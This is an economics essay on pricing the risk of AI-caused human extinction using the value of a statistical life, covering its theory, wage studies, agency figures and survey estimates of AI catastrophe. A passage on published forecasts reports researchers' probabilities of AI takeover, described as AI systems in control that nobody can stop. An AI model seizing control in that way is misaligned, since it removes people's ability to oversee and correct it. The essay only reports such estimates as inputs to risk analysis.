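# Pricing Catastrophic AI Risk with the Value of a Statistical Life

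## What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, expressed per death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from a hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $10 million. US agencies use roughly that figure to decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. A few economists now apply the VSL to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone.

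Each person in the example pays $1,000 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and dividing the payment by the risk reduction gives $10 million. This figure is the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in risk. It does not measure the worth of any particular person, nor is it a price for certain death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk has not agreed to die for $10 million. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron has proposed replacing the term with people's "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks", because the public takes "value" to mean intrinsic worth and takes "lives" literally.

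The formula behind the figure takes one step. Let w be a person's wealth, u(w) the utility (well-being on a numerical scale) of being alive with that wealth, and p the chance of dying in the period. If death counts as zero, expected utility is

(1 − p)u(w).

Now raise p by a small amount dp and hand the person dw dollars. Expected utility falls by u(w)dp, because the person is slightly less likely to be around to enjoy anything. It rises by (1 − p)u′(w)dw, where u′(w) is the extra utility from one more dollar. The payment exactly makes up for the risk when the two are equal:

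VSL = dw/dp = u(w) / [(1 − p)u′(w)].

The numerator is everything the person stands to lose by dying. Dividing by u′(w) converts that loss into dollars. The factor 1 − p reflects that money is useful only to a survivor, and it is so close to 1 at everyday levels of risk that it hardly matters. A richer person has a higher VSL because they have more to lose and because losing a dollar matters less to them. The VSL also depends on setting the utility of death to zero. Adding a positive constant to u at every level of wealth, while keeping death at zero, raises the VSL without changing the person's choices between monetary gambles. Theory therefore cannot determine the VSL, and economists have to estimate it from how people treat actual risks.

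In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) divides $10 million by average US consumption of about $56,000 a year. This values the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old at around 180 years of consumption.

Economists sometimes express the same trade-off per year of remaining life, called the value of a life-year. For someone with 40 years left, $10 million per life is $250,000 per life-year without discounting. Jones scales the value of a life this way, so the same person's figure ten years later, with 30 years left, is $7.5 million. The choice of unit affects how much weight older people's lives receive. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave elderly people a lower VSL because they had fewer years left. A public outcry, which Congress took up, forced it to back down.

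Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to remove or avoid a risk, and willingness to accept is the least a person would take to bear one. For a tiny risk, the formula gives the same rate for both, but the rates diverge as the risk grows. Hazard pay is a familiar example of willingness to accept. It is also an example of ex ante compensation, which is payment for bearing a risk, made before anyone knows whether the harm will occur. Workers keep the money even if they are never hurt. Damages that a court awards to a widow are not ex ante compensation, because the harm has already happened to a known person.

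### From lost earnings to small risks

The older method, used by courts and some economists, valued a life by the income that death would cut off, either in full or minus what the person would have consumed. When consumption is subtracted, a retiree's death counts as a gain. By the 1960s most economists thought the method unfit for valuing life, although they did not yet have a better one. It left out unpaid work and, more basically, the person's own wish to go on living.

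*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) draws on the archives of RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, to trace the replacement to an embarrassing military study. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. They had given the crews' lives zero weight. The Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. In an internal memo, RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer suggested valuing a crewman at the most the planners would give up to save him, which could be more than his training cost. For example, they might rather lose $15,000 of equipment than a man who cost $10,000 to train.

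Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, followed that idea in a 1963 dissertation. He calculated from the Air Force's rules on when to eject from a failing aircraft that it valued a pilot's life at no less than $270,000. Its spending on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a minimum between $1.17 million and $9 million. These figures measured the generals' willingness to pay, and the pilots had no say in them. Carlson also found that pilots accepted about $2,280 a year in extra pay for an added yearly risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life. (Banzhaf prints the risks as percentage points, but the division only works if they are plain probabilities.) Carlson never did the division. An individual choosing a job considered only a risk and a wage, and did not value a whole life.

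Carlson's supervisor, Thomas Schelling, joined the two halves. In *The life you save may be your own*, Schelling (1968) asked what it is worth to lower the statistical frequency of death, leaving aside the worth of human life as too large a subject for an economist. He argued that the value of a public safety measure should depend on how the people who might die trade money for risk, as observed in markets or reported in surveys. Schelling knew that people react differently to a known victim. Many will donate to a little girl who needs an operation, but hardly anyone responds to a tax shortfall that will slightly raise hospital deaths across a state. The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze had derived a value of this kind from expected utility a few years earlier, in French, and the British economist Michael Jones-Lee worked out the theory at length in the 1970s.

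Some critics have never accepted valuing risks instead of lives. They argue that particular people will die, and that not knowing who they are is a poor reason to value them at the rate for a small risk. Extinction is an unusual case for this objection because everyone would die, so we already know who the victims would be.

### The risk to be priced

The risk to price is the increase in the probability that everyone dies caused by a given act, such as training or releasing a model. From here on, p refers only to this added risk. The total risk of extinction also includes the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids and the AI systems that other developers would build anyway. Suppose the chance of extinction is 6% if a company releases a model and 5.9% if it does not. At a VSL of $10 million, the added risk comes to $10,000 for each person alive, whereas pricing the total risk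 by mistake would give $600,000. The added risk can be negative, for example if a system reduces the risk of extinction from pandemics by more than it raises the risk from other disasters.

Most published estimates are of totals. An exception is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran in May and June 2026 and reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, once for a world of slow AI progress and once for a world of rapid progress. The median answers were:

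| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The gap between the columns, eight percentage points by the end of the century, is a rough estimate of the risk that faster progress adds. It is rough because a world of rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, and because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive. The estimate covers the whole field, and dividing it among developers is a separate, harder task. The experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% in the world of rapid progress.

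Jones models a one-time extinction risk of 1%, falling within the next decade or so. In his model, spending on safety, however large, can remove at most half of that risk, or half a percentage point.

### Published estimates of the probability

The figures that economists quote most often come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put three versions of the question to different groups:

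| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Adding a limit of 100 years did not lower the median either. The answers look more like general impressions of danger than worked-out probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement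 of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He told Scientific American, for the article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from the doomers' point of view.

The VSL applies to deaths, but all three questions combine extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the estimate for extinction alone should be lower. However, the expected number of deaths depends on the mean, which is about three times the median on the first question because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of replies to that question ranged from 0% to 70%.

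Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, give far lower estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, their median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, compared with 6% among specialists in the various risks. They put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither had materially changed the other's views.

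Statements from the autumn of 2026 are mostly higher, and many cover short periods. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years at 10%, while calling the risk from current systems low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Several of the other statements are not strictly about extinction. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year alone, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems are in control and nobody can stop them. In the lecture that Wells (2026) transcribes in *Driverless*, he thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" in the process, which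 is a much weaker claim than that everyone would.

In a letter quoted by Faisal (2026) in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, Nikola Jurkovic of the testing organisation METR compared the odds that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 to a coin toss, unless developers slow down substantially. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites two more estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving
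 puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Calculating an added risk from a conditional estimate like Williams's also requires the same person's estimate for a world with the slowdown.

People who volunteer an estimate in public are not a random sample, and the choice of sample can affect the result more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the first question in the 2023 survey before the talks began. Their median fell in the band from 40% to 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as below 0.01%.

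An economist who studies dangerous jobs can look up how many roofers died last year. No such record can ever exist for extinction, so none of these figures can be checked against frequency data. The nearest substitute would be to trust whoever has forecast best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, using the 38 tournament questions that had come due. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the specialists had. For example, they gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. But across all the questions, short-range accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-range risk. Asking language models does not help either. Kauk put the survey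 question to 241 of them and got a median of 10% with little spread, which probably reflects the published polls.

The price depends on which risk estimate is used. At a VSL of $10 million, the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for 2030 gives a price of $10 per person. The researchers' median estimate of 5%, which has no date and includes disempowerment, gives $500,000. The second figure does not account for how the VSL itself changes at risks that large.

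## Estimating the value from wages in dangerous jobs

The dollar value in the calculation rests on firmer data than the probabilities do, and most of those data concern pay. Loggers die at work far more often than bookkeepers. If loggers earn extra for that, the extra pay shows how they trade money for risk. Economists call the extra pay for a more dangerous job, other things being equal, the wage-risk premium. Most of the work in estimating it is accounting for the other ways loggers and bookkeepers differ, including schooling, sex, region, hours and how much they mind danger.

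### From death counts to dollars

The calculation starts with fatality rates. Since 1992 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has run a census of fatal work injuries, checking each death against sources such as death certificates and compensation claims. For 2023 it counted 5,283 deaths, or 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers. The rate for loggers was 98.9. Researchers work out a separate rate for each combination of industry and occupation, so that they don't assign a miner's risk to a secretary at a mining company. Some of these groups are small enough that deaths are rare. A group of 20,000 workers at average risk can expect less than one death a year, so its rate may be zero one year and well above average the next. Researchers usually average several years to reduce this variation.

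They then attach these rates to a survey of individual workers and fit an equation of roughly this form:

ln(wage) = a + b × (fatal risk) + c × (injury risk) + d × (worker and job traits) + error.

The traits usually include age, schooling, union membership, region and broad type of work. Because the wage enters as a logarithm, b is a proportional change. If fatal risk is in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, b is the fraction by which pay rises for one more death per 100,000, and

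VSL = b × annual earnings × 100,000.

Suppose b is 0.002 and the average worker earns $50,000 a year. One more annual death per 100,000 workers then goes with 0.2% more pay, or $100 a year. A job with four more deaths per 100,000, an extra yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, pays $400 more. Among 25,000 people in such jobs, one more dies each year on average, and together they earn an extra $10 million, which is the VSL.

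The estimate depends on a 0.8% difference in pay. Night shifts, noise or a remote site can easily change wages by more than that. If the riskier jobs are also dirtier, and $200 of the $400 compensates workers for the dirt, the VSL is $5 million rather than $10 million.

Inferring workers' preferences from wage differences requires some theory. Safety costs employers money, so a firm can either spend more on safety or pay higher wages for riskier work. Workers choose among the resulting combinations of pay and risk. A worker who can choose freely takes a job where the extra pay for slightly more risk equals the least they would accept for it. The regression estimates the average extra pay per unit of added risk. The argument holds only for small changes in risk around the worker's current job, and it assumes that workers know the risks and can change jobs easily.

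### The main estimates

*The Value of Saving a Life* (Thaler and Rosen, 1976) set the pattern for later studies. It matched the wages of about 900 men in risky occupations, taken from a 1967 survey, to life insurers' figures on excess deaths by occupation. The result was about $200,000 per life in 1967 dollars, or a little under $2 million today. This may be too low for the general population, or at least unreliable, for two reasons. First, the insurers' figures covered deaths from all causes, so an occupation whose workers drank heavily looked dangerous even if the work was safe. Second, the average risk was about 1 in 1,000 a year, some 25 times the normal rate, which suggests that these men minded danger less than most people do.

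Later studies mostly used official counts of workplace deaths and got higher estimates. In 2003, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries. The median estimate for the US labour market was about $7 million in 2000 dollars, or $13 million in today's money, but individual estimates ranged from under $1 million to about $20 million.

A spread that wide suggests that the estimates reflect something besides danger, most likely differences between the workers. One way to deal with those differences is to follow the same people over time. When a man moves from a warehouse to a roofing crew, his intelligence and upbringing stay the same, so they drop out of a comparison of his pay before and after. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues, 2012) did this with a long-running US household survey and the federal count of workplace deaths.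 Its estimates ran from $4 million to $10 million, a much narrower range than in earlier studies, though an earlier draft had put the bottom at $6 million. The paper concluded that controlling for lasting differences between workers was probably the most important correction, and that how one did it mattered less.

*How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life* (Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues) found that ignoring unobserved differences between workers makes the VSL too high. The paper attributes this to some workers being better at staying safe. A sure-footed roofer, for example, can earn good money in a job with a high fatality rate while facing less danger than the rate implies. More accurate risk data raised the estimate, because errors in the recorded risk weaken its measured relationship with pay.

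Following workers from job to job also creates a problem, because people do not change jobs at random. They tend to leave bad employers for good ones, and a good employer may both pay more and be safer. Pay then rises as risk falls, which makes it look as if dangerous work earns no extra pay. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, examined this with records of jobs across Brazil from 2003 to 2010. They found that the common methods for following workers made the downward bias worse. Their remedy is to control for the employer as well, so that a firm's generally higher pay is not mistaken for compensation for danger.

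Kurt Lavetti's 2020 study of deckhands in the Bering Sea covers a much smaller setting but doesn't rely on job changes. Weather and new fishing rules changed the danger on a given boat from one season to the next, so Lavetti could compare the same man's pay on the same vessel at different levels of risk. The usual methods gave biased answers here too. Lavetti also found that deckhands were less averse to a small increase in risk when the risk was already higher.

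*Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023), a review of the field, describes "persistent credibility challenges". Following workers over time reduced the bias from unmeasured ability and revealed other biases. This assessment seems fair, since the method has improved a great deal since 1976 but the estimates have not converged on a single number.

### What can distort the figure

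The most obvious problem is that the people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs, and employers only have to pay enough to attract them. A bookkeeper who would refuse to go logging for an extra $40,000 has no effect on the loggers' premium. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) studied an extreme case, using 430,000 US soldiers' decisions on whether to re-enlist between 2002 and 2010, when bonuses and death rates both varied a lot. The implied VSL was $500,000 to $900,000, roughly a tenth of the civilian figure. These soldiers are young and have already volunteered once, so their figure is not a good estimate for the whole population, but it shows how much the answer depends on who is in the sample.

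Workers also choose jobs that suit their talents. A gifted roofer might make a poor clerk, and the data include only the wage in the job each person chose. Economists who correct for this in US survey data get VSLs three to four times as high as conventional estimates.

The most hostile criticism concerns unmeasured features of the job. The economist Peter Dorman has argued since the 1990s that the wage premium for risk is largely an artefact of differences between industries. Some capital-intensive industries are dangerous but may pay well for other reasons. In 1998 Dorman and Paul Hagstrom controlled for industry characteristics and found clear signs of a risk premium only among union members. In *Risk without reward* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman relayed a more recent version of the critique, which calls the method "highly unreliable" and points out that danger is the only job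 characteristic with a literature claiming to find compensation. Gelman went further in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), writing that there is "no evidence" that workers demand higher wages to take deadlier jobs.

Defenders of the method answer that the older risk data were too coarse for this test. If every worker in an industry has the same recorded risk, controlling for industry removes most of the variation that the regression needs. Finer data record different risks for a roofer and a receptionist at the same construction firm. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, still call the wage premium the "most enduring measure" of how people make decisions about their own health and safety. Dorman is right that the coefficient is fragile, but "no evidence" is too strong because studies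 that follow individual workers find a premium.

Employers' power over wages probably pushes the estimate down. In a town with one sawmill, the mill can pay less than the full premium for risk because its workers have nowhere else to work. In a larger market, finding a job still takes time and luck, and some people find one that is both better paid and safer. A regression that compares them with less lucky workers will understate how much extra pay either group would want for taking on more risk.

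Mistaken beliefs about risk can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the extra risk in the example is really 1 in 25,000, so the regression gives a VSL of $10 million. If workers accept the $400 believing the risk is 1 in 50,000, their true VSL is $20 million. If they believe it is 1 in 12,500, their true VSL is $5 million.

Selective publication can also bias the estimates upwards. A negative VSL would mean that people pay to be in danger, so a researcher who gets one looks for a mistake. An implausibly high estimate is less likely to be checked in this way. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles estimated in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* (2012) that correcting for this selection cuts the average VSL from wage studies by 70% to 80%, which would turn $10 million into $2 million or $3 million. Viscusi replied in 2015 that the bias is smaller in studies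 based on the federal census of workplace deaths. The corrected estimates from those studies are higher, and their margins of error include the figures that agencies use. Viscusi's role in developing the government's approach matters here, but there is also an independent reason to prefer the census data, which is that errors in measured risk bias the VSL downwards.

Several of these biases work in opposite directions, so no one can calculate their net effect. The estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three or four.

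### Surveys and purchases

Economists can also ask people what they would pay to lower a risk. These stated-preference surveys can cover any kind of death and can include retirees and parents answering for their children. Their main weakness is that the answers barely change with the size of the risk. Someone might offer $100 to remove a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and $120 to remove one five times as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second $2.4 million. Surveys also tend to give lower values than wage studies. When Kochi, Hubbell and Kramer combined estimates from both methods in 2006, the average was about $2.8 million from surveys and $9.6 million from wages, both in 2000 dollars.

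Researchers can also check estimates from wages against what people actually spend on smoke detectors, bicycle helmets and safer cars. Most of these purchases are all-or-nothing, so a person who buys a $30 helmet shows that the protection is worth at least $30 to them, but it could be worth $300. This is partly why estimates from purchases are often lower than those from wages.

Government choices also provide estimates. In 1987 the federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that drivers in states that raised the limit saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth about $1.5 million in 1997 dollars. This figure reflects the tradeoff that voters and legislators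 accepted, and drivers themselves might have chosen differently.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite a 2025 review of this literature by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It covers 277 studies from 49 countries, including 30 new US studies between 2009 and 2023. Hubbell and Krupnick think that this long record of scrutiny leaves the remaining uncertainty "well within acceptable levels" for public policy. They are surely right for a road barrier that costs a tenth of what it saves, but the uncertainty could change a decision when costs and benefits are nearly equal.

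### The figures governments use

The round figure of $10 million is now on the low side of official US practice. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). For an added extinction risk of 0.1%, the HHS range alone would put the price between $6,600 and $21,500 per person.

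These increases come from adjustments for inflation and rising incomes, not from new evidence about how people treat risk. The Transportation Department started with its 2012 figure of $9.1 million. Kearsley makes the same adjustments to a central value of $9.0 million for 2013, which came from a literature review by Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt. The projections assume that the VSL grows in step with real earnings, at about 1.1% a year, and reach $15.6 million by 2035.

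The health department also publishes a value per life-year, based on a 40-year-old and with later years discounted. At a 3% discount rate, the 40.7 remaining years count as 23.1, each worth $611,000. At 7%, they count as 13.7, each worth $1.03 million. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% therefore increases the value of a year by about two-thirds but does not change the VSL.

Other rich countries use lower figures than the United States. Britain's Department for Transport uses roughly £2 million, based on surveys from the 1990s, and Australian guidance from 2024 recommends about A$5.7 million. The gap is much larger than the difference in incomes, and a good part of it probably comes from whether the value is estimated from surveys or wages.

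The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on the oldest studies. Its default value of a statistical life, according to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million today. The agency derived it from 26 studies it had gathered by 1997, 21 of them about wages. In 2004 its air office switched to a lower figure, $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, taken from three newer reviews, including Viscusi and Aldy's. That figure never went through scientific peer review, and the agency later returned to the old one. The EPA has been working on revised guidance since at least 2010.

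That default is still official policy, but in January 2026 the agency stopped applying it where it mattered most. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reductions in fine particles and ozone, though it would still estimate tons of emissions. It said earlier analyses had given the public a false sense of precision, especially when they multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. The turbine analysis estimates the rule's net cost savings at $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, and gives no dollar value for any health effect. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said that declining to put a dollar value on health effects did not mean ignoring them. The agency said it would resume monetizing them once its updated models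 met "rigorous" standards.

Reducing these two pollutants had accounted for most of the measured benefits of federal regulation for decades. In comments carried by Newsday, Viscusi called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented". Hubbell, who used to lead the team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, and Krupnick object that the agency still gives dollar figures for costs and discusses their uncertainty in only six lines. Their argument is stronger, because uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a wide range, and leaving the benefit out of a comparison in dollars has the same effect as setting it to zero. A regulator who applied the agency's rule to AI would have to leave out extinction risk before almost anything else.

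Economists outside government have continued to do these calculations. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant rollback alone, the health losses were more than twice the agency's estimate of the cost savings.

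### The conditions behind the data

The typical worker in these studies faces a yearly risk of death of around 1 in 25,000. Jones's one-time extinction risk of 1% is 250 times that, and the AI researchers' median of 5% is 1,250 times. Even loggers face a risk of only about 1 in 1,000 a year, a tenth of Jones's figure. Some forecasts fall within the range of the data, including the superforecasters' one in a million for 2030, so whether scale is a problem depends on which forecast one accepts.

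The deaths in the data are also close to independent. When a roofer dies in a fall, the rest of the crew usually survives, and the roofer's family may collect insurance or workers' compensation. A worker who accepts $400 for a slightly higher chance of dying assumes that other people will survive the accident and that the family will be able to spend the money. No wage study includes a job in which one accident kills the worker, the heirs and everyone else, so wages don't include a premium for that risk.

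The data cover adults who took their jobs knowing at least something about the danger. They include no children and few people past retirement age, and the studies that follow individuals over time have often kept only men. Agencies apply the figure to everyone, but they have not always agreed on how. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value minors' lives at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million each. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew that guidance in February 2026, partly because it feared that courts would strike down safety rules that relied on it.

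## Adding up individual values to price a risk to everyone

Agencies work out the benefit of a safety rule by multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths they expect the rule to prevent. The same arithmetic gives a price for an added risk of extinction. If an act raises the chance of dying by p for each of N people, its cost is

p × VSL × N.

The first two terms are the price for one person. At $10 million, an added risk of one in a million costs $10 a head, which comes to $3.4 billion for the 340 million people in the United States. Larger risks scale up in proportion:

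| Added risk | Per person | United States | World, at the US VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $3.4 billion | $83 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion | $8.3 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $830 trillion |

At a risk of 1 in 100, the American total exceeds the country's annual output (about $29 trillion in 2024). The table uses a VSL of $10 million throughout, even for a risk far larger than those in the wage data.

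The formula omits future generations and whether the deaths happen all at once. These omissions make the sum easy to defend to a finance ministry, but they are also the main reason to doubt it.

### From one country to the world

The last column of the table gives everyone on earth the American VSL. One can defend that as a moral choice, but it no longer describes how people trade money for risk, because most people could not pay what an American would. Income in Burundi was about $260 per person in 2015. To match the $1,000 that an American would pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, a Burundian would have to pay almost four years' income.

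The alternative is to let the VSL rise with income. Economists describe how fast it rises by the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage change in the VSL that goes with a 1% change in income. Writing η for the elasticity and Y for income per head, the VSL in another country is

VSL(country) = VSL(US) × [Y(country) / Y(US)]^η.

If η is 1, a country with a tenth of US income has a tenth of the US VSL, and people everywhere would give up the same share of their income to avoid the same risk. If η is 0.5, the poorer country's VSL is about a third of the US VSL, so its people would give up a larger share of their income than Americans would.

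With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income in every country. US output was about $85,000 a head in 2024, so a VSL of $10 million is about 118 times income. Each country's total is then 118 × p × income per head × population. Income per head times population is the country's output, so the world total is 118 × p × world output. A 1% risk is therefore valued at 1.18 years of world output, or about $130 trillion at 2024 levels. That is less than a sixth of the $830 trillion in the table. The United States, with 4% of the world's people, accounts for about a quarter of the smaller total.

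In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi estimated the elasticity from surveys that asked people in many countries what they would pay for safety. They found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Estimates from wages look similar, at about 0.5 across US studies and 1.1 across studies from other countries. A higher elasticity at low incomes makes sense because a family that spends most of its money on food has little left for safety.

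With an elasticity of 1, a US VSL of $9.6 million and 2015 incomes, the formula gives $18.3 million for Bermuda, $7.4 million for the United Kingdom and $45,000 for Burundi. The average for low-income countries is $107,000. That average would be $931,000 with the US elasticity of 0.52, and about $1,000 with an elasticity of 2, which some estimates for the lowest VSLs support. A VSL of $107,000 implies that someone earning $620 a year would pay $11 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. A VSL of $931,000 implies they would pay $93, or 15% of a year's income, which is hard to believe.

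The world total is less sensitive to the poorest countries than to the middle-income ones. Using an income elasticity of 0.52 instead of 1 everywhere would roughly double the total, and China and India would account for a large part of the increase. The evidence for these countries is thin, because the wage studies cover only 13 countries besides the United States, most of them rich. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019) point out in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that economists know much less about how lower-income populations value reductions in their risk of death. The country figures are therefore extrapolated from the wages of Americans in dangerous jobs such as roofing and logging, and whether it is fair to act on them is a separate question.

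### Earlier sums for extinction

People put a price on human extinction well before anyone applied the method to AI. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, was worth running. Some people feared that its collisions could produce an exotic form of matter that would destroy the earth. Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of this each year for ten years, or 1 in a million in total.

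*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), an article about whether a court could stop a similar machine in Switzerland, describes Posner's calculation. Posner started with the value of about $5 million per life that wage studies then gave, and cut it a hundredfold to $50,000 because the risk was so remote. He reasoned that the rate people demand for accepting a risk of death rises with the risk. It might be infinite for a 1-in-2 chance of death and fall to nothing for the smallest risks. At $50,000 each, six billion lives come to $300 trillion, which Posner doubled as a crude allowance for future lives. Discounting reduced the $600 trillion to $500 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $500 million.

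Posner estimated the scientific benefits at $2.1 billion, using a yearly figure he admitted was arbitrary, and the costs of building and running the machine at $1.7 billion. That left a surplus of $400 million. Subtracting the $500 million for the risk turned the surplus into a $100 million loss, and Posner suggested that the machine might not be worth running.

Johnson, a law professor, first objected that the answer was too sensitive to its inputs. Raising the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life to $35,000 turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. (Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives, which would reduce the gain to about $950 million.) Most of the change comes from the scientific benefits, so the example illustrates the difficulty of valuing physics more than that of valuing lives.

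Johnson's second objection was to valuing a life at $50,000. He argued that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. Someone who eats a peach carrying a lethal germ dies whether the odds of picking that peach were one in a billion or one in three. If people demand disproportionately little compensation for tiny risks, Johnson thought, they are being irrational, and he saw no reason to build that irrationality into the calculation. Restoring the value of $5 million per life raises the cost of extinction to $30 quadrillion. At Posner's odds, the expected loss is then $30 billion, many times any benefit that either of them had considered.

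Johnson was right to reject the $50,000, but there is a better reason to reject it. The VSL is a rate of exchange, so it could in principle differ between small and large risks. But in the standard formula it depends on the size of the risk only through the factor 1 − p. That factor changes by less than a hundredth of one percent between a risk of 1 in 25,000 and one of 1 in 10 million, so theory doesn't support a hundredfold cut. Surveys don't support one either, since their answers imply a higher VSL for smaller risks. The fact that some people ignore remote dangers completely is weak evidence that they would agree to bear them for nothing. Even if Posner were right, the argument would not lower the price of most of the risks that people now attribute to AI. On Posner's curve, a 1% risk should cost more than $5 million a life.

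### Asteroids and the people alive now

Asteroids are an easier case than colliders, because craters give some idea of how often large ones hit. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost of preventing impacts big enough to end humanity. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with such risks, the estimate was about $2.50 per life-year saved. A figure this low depends on counting the lives of people who would be born later if humanity survived.

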